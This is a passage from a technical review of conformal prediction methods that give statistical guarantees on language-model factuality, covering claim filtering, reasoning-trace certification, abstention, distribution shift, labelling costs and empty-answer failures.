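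Despite the overlap, the text doesn't show that the later paper builds on the earlier one. Mohri and Hashimoto name *Conformal Risk Control* as the closest work because of its application to labels arranged in a tree. There, a system that is unsure of the exact label can return a broader category covering all the labels beneath it, much like replacing "Hodgenville" with "Kentucky". They say their work differs in that it uses entailment instead of a tree, applies the idea to language models, and guarantees correctness instead of bounding a risk.

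Mohri and Hashimoto contrast their method with *Conformal Language Modeling*. They describe its answer sets as an approximation to the true confidence set, and say that sets in general are "difficult to interpret and act upon". *Conformal Language Modeling* came out about eight months before their paper, but their discussion of related work doesn't mention its component selection, the part most like their own method. Their proof adapts the nested conformal prediction of Gupta, Kuchibhotla and Ramdas (2022), in which the prediction sets grow steadily with the threshold.

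The documented influence is therefore limited to one idea in *Conformal Risk Control*, which Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge as similar but do not use as a tool. Both groups' statistical methods start from split conformal prediction. The two groups appear to have developed the filtering of statements independently. Mohri and Hashimoto cite the paper that contains component selection, so they may well have known about it, but their method does not depend on it.

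### Reasoning steps that depend on one another

Scoring each claim separately suits biographies better than proofs, because the filter can remove a step that later steps rely on. The remaining steps can still be useful. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵ and wrongly took i⁻²⁵ to be i (it is −i). The filter removed that step, which left the reader with only that term to work out.

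*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which filtering claims one at a time removes a step that a later step depends on. A model has to find two unknown coordinates on a straight line. It computes the slope in two ways, sets the two expressions equal and solves for the first unknown. The filter deletes the second expression but keeps the step that sets "these" equal, which no longer makes sense.

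Their stricter standard, coherent factuality, requires each claim to be deducible from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims kept before it. To apply it, GPT-4o draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it. As described in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026), the filter keeps the claims whose risk score is at or below a threshold, then deletes any that depend, directly or indirectly, on a removed claim. Suppose step 2 has a risk score of 0.6, and step 3, which depends on it, has a score of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.4, a claim-by-claim filter keeps step 3 but removes step 2. The coherent filter removes both at that threshold and keeps both at 0.6 or above.

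Calibration finds, for each example, how far the threshold can rise before some filtered version contains an error or an unsupported step. Split conformal prediction then uses these values to set the threshold for new examples. On problems from MATH and from FELM, another collection with checked answers, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping at least 80% of the claims. Calibration that ignored the graph missed the stricter target.

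Rubin-Toles and colleagues cannot ensure that GPT-4o's graphs are valid, though they found them good enough in practice. Their definition also allows logically sound digressions that never address the question. They present their work as an extension of Mohri and Hashimoto's, and cite Quach and colleagues in a list of earlier applications of conformal prediction to language.

A simpler option is to keep everything before the first suspicious step. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) describe a version called CROP in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*. In one example, James has 90 Pokémon cards, loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The model's third step gives a new total of 104, which leaves out the lost cards. That step's risk score was 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the two steps before it. Another model continued from those two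 steps and found the right total, 96.

Raising the threshold can only lengthen the kept opening, and any error already in it stays. The loss is therefore monotone, and CROP takes its guarantee directly from conformal risk control. This is as clear an example of influence from one of the four papers as any in this literature. The guarantee covers errors that the annotators marked and holds on average over all reasoning traces, with an empty opening counted as a success.

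At α = 0.05, CROP kept 97.2% of steps on arithmetic problems and 81.6% on grade-school word problems. A rule that accepted or rejected whole traces kept 95.8% and 77.9%, so the gain was small, and on the word problems it was within the margin of error. When Cheung and colleagues had four models finish the solutions, starting from the kept opening beat the best alternative in five of eight comparisons, by up to 5.5 percentage points, but a Llama model did slightly worse on both datasets. When the kept opening of a wrong solution included the first error, accuracy was 20 points lower than if the model had seen only the question.

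### Answering only when confident

The idea of declining to answer comes from work older than any of Schuster's papers. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) traces it to selective classification, in which a classifier abstains when its confidence is too low, and cites 2017 work by Geifman and El-Yaniv. Selective generation applies the same idea to free text from a language model.

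Methods of this kind limit either the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer or the share of the system's answers that are wrong. If a system answers 20 of 100 questions and 10 of its answers are wrong, the first error rate is 10% and the second is 50%.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit the rate of wrong answers over all questions. Their system samples several answers from Gemini Pro and prompts the model to judge which ones agree. It returns the answer with the most matches, or abstains if there are too few. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. A stricter threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so the loss is monotone and conformal risk control applies unchanged.

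On a dataset with long responses, the system abstained much less often than one that used the model's probabilities, and on short trivia answers the two were about equal. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that comparing samples for agreement can't detect when a model is consistently sure of something false. Their guarantee comes from an earlier paper, *Conformal Risk Control*, and they credit another, *Conformal Language Modeling*, for the probability baseline and the usual way of matching answers. Adam Fisch is a coauthor of all three papers.

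A user who has just received an answer will probably care more about the second rate, which is harder to control because it is one of the non-monotone losses discussed earlier.

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (2023) targets this rate, also known as the false discovery rate, and judges correctness by entailment. It requires the answer to entail the reference, the reverse of Mohri and Hashimoto's test. If the reference is "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", the answer "Lincoln was born in Kentucky in 1812" passes because it entails the reference, even though he was born in 1809. Conformal factuality would reject that answer but accept "Lincoln was born in the United States", which the newer test rejects as too vague. A user can therefore get a valid guarantee from either method and still be misled, by a false detail under selective generation or by missing detail under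 conformal factuality. The 2025 paper on code extends the approach to use automatically generated unit tests in place of a reference answer. It cites Quach and colleagues, along with Mohri and Hashimoto, as earlier ways to control hallucination with a guarantee.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, limit the error rate among answered questions to α with probability 1−δ. For each threshold, they count how many calibration questions the system would answer and how many of those answers are wrong, then compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. They choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is at most α. With their exact binomial bound, this is equivalent to the test Quach and colleagues use, restricted to answered questions.

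The exact bound needs far less data than the simpler Hoeffding bound. At δ = 0.05, certifying a 5% error rate at a single threshold takes 59 answers without a mistake under the exact bound and 600 under the Hoeffding bound. On trivia questions at α = 0.05, the Hoeffding bound gave no usable threshold for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in any of 100 random splits, while the exact bound gave one in every split. With the exact bound, the model answered 62% of the questions with an error rate of 4.0%, compared with 8.8% when it answered all of them.

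The proof covers a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided among them. It does not apply to the pseudocode for the experiments, which tests every calibration score as a threshold at the full δ and doesn't stop at the first failure. Average error rates still stayed within the 5% limit in all but two settings. In one, a threshold passed in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average error was 5.5%. In the other, a threshold passed in only one split, and the error was 5.7%. Thresholds that pass so rarely have probably passed by luck, which the correction for multiple tests is meant to prevent.

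Dong and Shinnou cite *Conformal Language Modeling* as an example of a method that returns sets, but do not cite *Conformal Risk Control*. They also mention *Conformal Alignment* (2024), by Gui, Jin and Ren, as earlier conformal work on when to trust a model's output.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue for measuring accuracy only on the questions a system answers, since users can see whether it has answered. Users of their method choose how often the system should answer, and a formula gives a lower bound on the accuracy of those answers. Suppose 60 of 100 calibration answers are correct, the system answers half of all questions, and it keeps at least 75% of the correct answers. The bound is then 0.75 × 0.60 / 0.51, or about 88%, where the 0.01 added to the answer rate of 0.50 allows for the finite calibration set.

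The stated guarantee is only approximate for small calibration sets because the derivation treats the 60% accuracy measured on the calibration set as the true accuracy. With 100 examples, the true accuracy could easily be 55%, which would lower the bound to about 81%. In tests on six datasets, an uncertainty score built from the model's internal representations gave the highest accuracy on answered questions, 75% on average.

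Xu and colleagues cite *Conformal Risk Control* as the tool behind the earlier abstention method, but they reject that method's target. They also cite *Conformal Language Modeling* for replacing correctness with admissibility, and argue that this standard can let incomplete or misleading answers through.

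## Where the guarantees fall short in use

Most tests of these methods split one dataset at random, calibrate on one part and measure errors on the other, so the two parts are exchangeable by design. In real use, people can ask anything, the operator may replace the model, and labelled examples cost money. Several papers from 2026 simulate these conditions on benchmarks.

### When new questions differ from old ones

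Quach and colleagues assume that prompts, together with the tests for acceptable answers, are drawn independently from one distribution. A chatbot conversation breaks this assumption because each question depends on the answers before it. Treating a whole conversation as a single example can avoid this problem. Cheung and colleagues do this with reasoning traces, whose steps may depend on one another in any way. But then a hundred conversations count as only a hundred examples, however long they are, and the guarantee still fails if the topics change over time.

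Replacing the model also breaks exchangeability, even if the questions stay the same. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on the conformal factuality filter in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving the model reference texts along with the question.) They calibrated the filter on 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, which contained claims from GPT-4, and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was large on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target but deleted many more true claims, and they became less reliable with other small models.

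The change of model may not account for the whole drop, because the standard for "factual" also changed. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the GPT-4 claims by hand, using Google, whereas Chen and colleagues had another model, gpt-5-nano, compare the Qwen claims with a reference text.

In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply as the share rose, and on mathematics it dropped quickly even at 10%. Planting the same share of false claims in the calibration set brought factuality back to the target. But the scores did not distinguish the planted claims from true ones, so the filter became much stricter and left many more answers empty.

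Cheung and colleagues tested how CROP, their filter for reasoning traces, performs when the task changes. When they calibrated it separately on each of six datasets with a 5% target, between 4.3% and 5.1% of the openings it kept contained an error. When they trained the risk scores and set the threshold on arithmetic, then applied both to grade-school word problems, the error rate was 14.8%. Keeping every trace whole would have given about 21%, so the transferred filter reduced the error rate by less than a third.

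In the other direction, from word problems to arithmetic, the error rate was 5.1%. A likely reason for the difference is that only about 8% of the arithmetic traces contain an error, so a rule calibrated on them can be lenient. The 5.1% is not evidence that the guarantee held, because exchangeability failed in both directions.

### Reweighting the calibration set

One response is to give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new questions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, do this without any labels from the new domain:

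1. Convert the old and new prompts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.
2. Train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. An old prompt that the classifier finds hard to distinguish from the new ones gets a high weight.
3. Add one infinite score, with a weight equal to the largest of the others, to stand for the unseen example.
4. Use the weighted (1−α) quantile of the scores as the threshold.

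Suppose there are nine calibration examples and α = 0.2. The three with the highest scores resemble the new domain and have a weight of 2 each, while the other six have a weight of 0.5 each. The infinite score adds 2, so the total weight is 6 + 3 + 2 = 11, and at least 80% of it, or 8.8, must be at or below the threshold. The eight smallest scores have a combined weight of 7 and all nine have 9, so the threshold is the ninth smallest score, rather than the eighth as it would be without weights.

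Lin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. Standard conformal prediction missed its 90% coverage target on more than half the pairs for several of the 16 models. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model and made the prediction sets only modestly larger, though some pairs still missed the target.

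The theorem guarantees coverage of 1−α minus a gap. The gap is small if the model's scores behave similarly on prompts with similar embeddings, but checking this requires labels from the new domain. The method also needs a batch of prompts from that domain in advance, and Lin and colleagues have not extended it to free text. It would not have helped with the switch from GPT-4 to Qwen, because the weights depend only on the prompts. If the questions stay the same, the weights are all about equal and the threshold barely changes.

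A more dependable remedy is to label some examples from the new population. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) keep the old model and split a small labelled sample from the new population in two. One half trains an "audit" model to predict where the old model will be wrong, and the other calibrates the prediction sets. Average coverage is then valid whatever the shift, because the calibration examples come from the population the system now serves. The method is for classifiers, but calibrating on newly labelled examples also works for text.

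### How many labels a guarantee needs

Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 labelled answers per dataset, and their results had a standard deviation of about 0.09 between random splits. This variation includes noise from both the 25 calibration answers and the 25 test answers. At an 80% target, each source alone would produce a standard deviation of just under 0.08. Only the calibration noise affects the user, and more calibration data reduces it.

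For independent examples with continuous scores, the true coverage that a calibration set produces follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k. Here k is the rank of the score that serves as the threshold. With n = 25 and α = 0.2, k is 21. The same calculation for larger sets gives:

| Calibration examples | Standard deviation of true coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 75% |
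|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.076 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.039 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.018 | Under 0.5% |

The standard deviation is roughly √(α(1−α)/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels. For many purposes, a few hundred examples are enough at an 80% target.

Stricter targets require more examples. Under Learn then Test, certifying a 1% error rate at a single threshold with 95% confidence takes 299 examples without a failure, because a system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 299 with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, just under 5%. A single failure raises the requirement to 473 examples. Even a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass the 299-example test only 22% of the time, so a developer who wants a good system to pass reliably needs many more examples than the minimum.

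One example can also require many judgements. The two main datasets in the CROP experiments contain 2,819 traces with 19,311 steps. Cheung and colleagues used a fifth of the traces, with roughly 3,900 steps, for calibration and three fifths to train the risk scores. Annotators can label fewer steps with CROP by stopping at the first error in each trace, because later labels don't affect the threshold.

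### Cheaper labels and their errors

CATs and one version of CALM avoid labels by comparing early predictions with the full model's, but a guarantee that answers are true requires a way to check them. An automatic admission function takes the least effort, and it is safe if it errs only by rejecting good answers. The exact-match rule that Quach and colleagues used for trivia nearly meets this condition. It may reject "Great Britain" when the reference is "United Kingdom", which leads to more sampling than necessary, but it rarely accepts a wrong answer.

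Word-overlap tests can accept a false sentence as correct. For sentences in X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues required a ROUGE-L score of only 0.4, a cut-off they chose empirically. If the radiologist wrote "there is no pleural effusion" and the model wrote "there is pleural effusion", the score would be 0.89, even though the sentences have opposite meanings. A filter calibrated with this test can therefore meet its stated error level and still show doctors false findings.

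Language models can judge meaning better, and many recent experiments use them as judges. The guarantee then covers only the judge's verdicts. If the judge finds an error in at most a share α of filtered answers and overlooks a real error in a further share η, the true error rate can be as high as α + η, or 8% when α = 0.05 and η = 0.03. If the judge rejects true claims, the guarantee still holds, but the filter deletes more.

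Small error rates on single claims also add up over an answer. If a judge wrongly accepts 3% of claims and its errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one mistake of this kind.

Chen and colleagues compared gpt-5-nano with two graduate students on 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77.0% of claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model judges claims about as well as a person. But labels that judges disagree on for about a quarter of claims are a weak basis for a 95% guarantee, whether a person or a model provides them. The researchers instructed the model to mark ambiguous claims as false, which pushes its errors in the safer direction.

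*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) used the same model to write answers and to judge the claims in those answers. This is riskier than using a separate model as the judge, because a model may accept its own misconceptions, though the judge was also given the reference answer and the retrieved documents.

Another option is to combine a small labelled set with a larger unlabelled one. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* includes a semi-supervised version that predicts the missing labels and allows for errors in those predictions. A developer with a model judge can similarly have people check a random sample of filtered answers to estimate η. But showing that η is at most 1% with 95% confidence again requires people to check 299 answers and find no missed errors.

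### Empty answers

Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as a success, and Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that their threshold can leave answers uninformative or empty. At strict targets this can happen to most answers.

Rehman and Yeh applied the filter to a system that searches for documents up to three times, using what it finds to write the next query. They tested two models on 60 questions from each of three datasets, with 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and averaged over 100 random splits. At a 95% target, between 95.8% and 97.2% of answers contained no unsupported claim. But only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers contained any claims at all. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the datasets:

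| Dataset | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

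A stricter target made the remaining answers more reliable on TriviaQA but hardly did so on Natural Questions, where the filter met its target mainly by returning nothing. The 71.7% in the table is an average of the rates from separate splits, and the overall figures imply only about 63% when all the splits are pooled. A user who saw "95% factual" would badly overestimate the reliability of the answers that the filter did return.

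Part of the problem is the tiny calibration set. With n = 30 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the largest of the 30 calibration scores, so a single false claim with a very high score can make the filter delete almost everything. This threshold gives average coverage of 30/31, or 96.8%, which is stricter than the 95% the user requested. A larger calibration set would remove that excess, but it would not improve the claim scores. Rehman and Yeh scored each claim by how closely it matched retrieved documents relevant to the question, and a false claim on the right topic can match them very well.

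Chen and colleagues propose several measures that expose this problem. The *non-empty rate* is the share of answers with at least one claim left after filtering, and *non-vacuous empirical factuality* is the share of those answers that contain no false claim. *Sufficient correctness* is the share of all answers with enough correct information to answer the question. *Conditional sufficient correctness* is the share of answers sufficient before filtering that are still sufficient afterwards. If 80 of 100 answers are sufficient before filtering and 40 of them still are afterwards, sufficient correctness is 40% and conditional sufficient correctness is 50%.

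In their experiments on biographies, the filter kept few of the true claims at high factuality targets, whichever scoring method they used. Under their formula, the conditional measure is the plain one divided by the share of answers that were sufficient before filtering, so it can never be lower. They report that it consistently matched or exceeded the plain measure and take this as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content, but the formula guarantees that result whatever the filter removes. The non-empty rate and sufficient correctness are more informative.

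### Failures hidden in the average

A system can also return useful answers and meet its error target on average while exceeding that target for a particular group of inputs. With CROP's target set at 5%, Cheung and colleagues found an error in 2.8% to 4.8% of the openings it kept from traces with fewer than ten steps, but in 9.7% of those from longer traces. On arithmetic, the error rate rose from 2.3% for the simplest problems to 7.3% for the most complex.

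Traces without any error always count as successes, so the overall error rate understates how often the method fails on traces with errors. In about 30% to 38% of those traces, depending on where the first error occurred, the opening that the method kept still included an error. This is consistent with the guarantee, but a reader might easily assume that a 5% error level means the method catches 95% of faulty reasoning.

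Calibrating each group separately helps if the groups can be identified at the time of use, as they can with trace length, but five groups with 500 examples each would require 2,500 labelled examples. Overlapping groups need a more flexible method. Zhou and colleagues use one, with groups defined by how reliable the audit model expects the old model to be. They use quantile regression to fit a threshold made up of a baseline plus an adjustment for each group, so that coverage reaches 1−α within every group. If the audit model puts inputs in the wrong groups, coverage can fall below 1−α within groups defined by the old model's true reliability.

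Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied this kind of adjustment to claim filtering in *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*. Their threshold depends on features of the prompt, such as its topic, so the guarantee holds across those features and not just on average. They also let the error level vary. When meeting a 95% guarantee would mean deleting most of an answer about an obscure person, the system can keep more of the answer and attach a weaker guarantee, perhaps 70%. These guarantees still cover only the features the developer chose, and Lin and colleagues point out that handling a shift this way requires specifying its form in advance.

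Cherian, Gibbs and Candès also train the claim scores to keep as many claims as possible after calibration. Better scores address the cause of empty answers, because if every true claim scored above every false one, the filter could delete the false claims and keep the rest. Using a larger model as the scorer does not reliably improve the scores. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, preserved sufficient answers as well as the 32-billion-parameter version did. Giving the scorer the reference text helped more consistently, and on biographies a small model trained to recognize entailment matched or beat the language models with a fraction of the computation.
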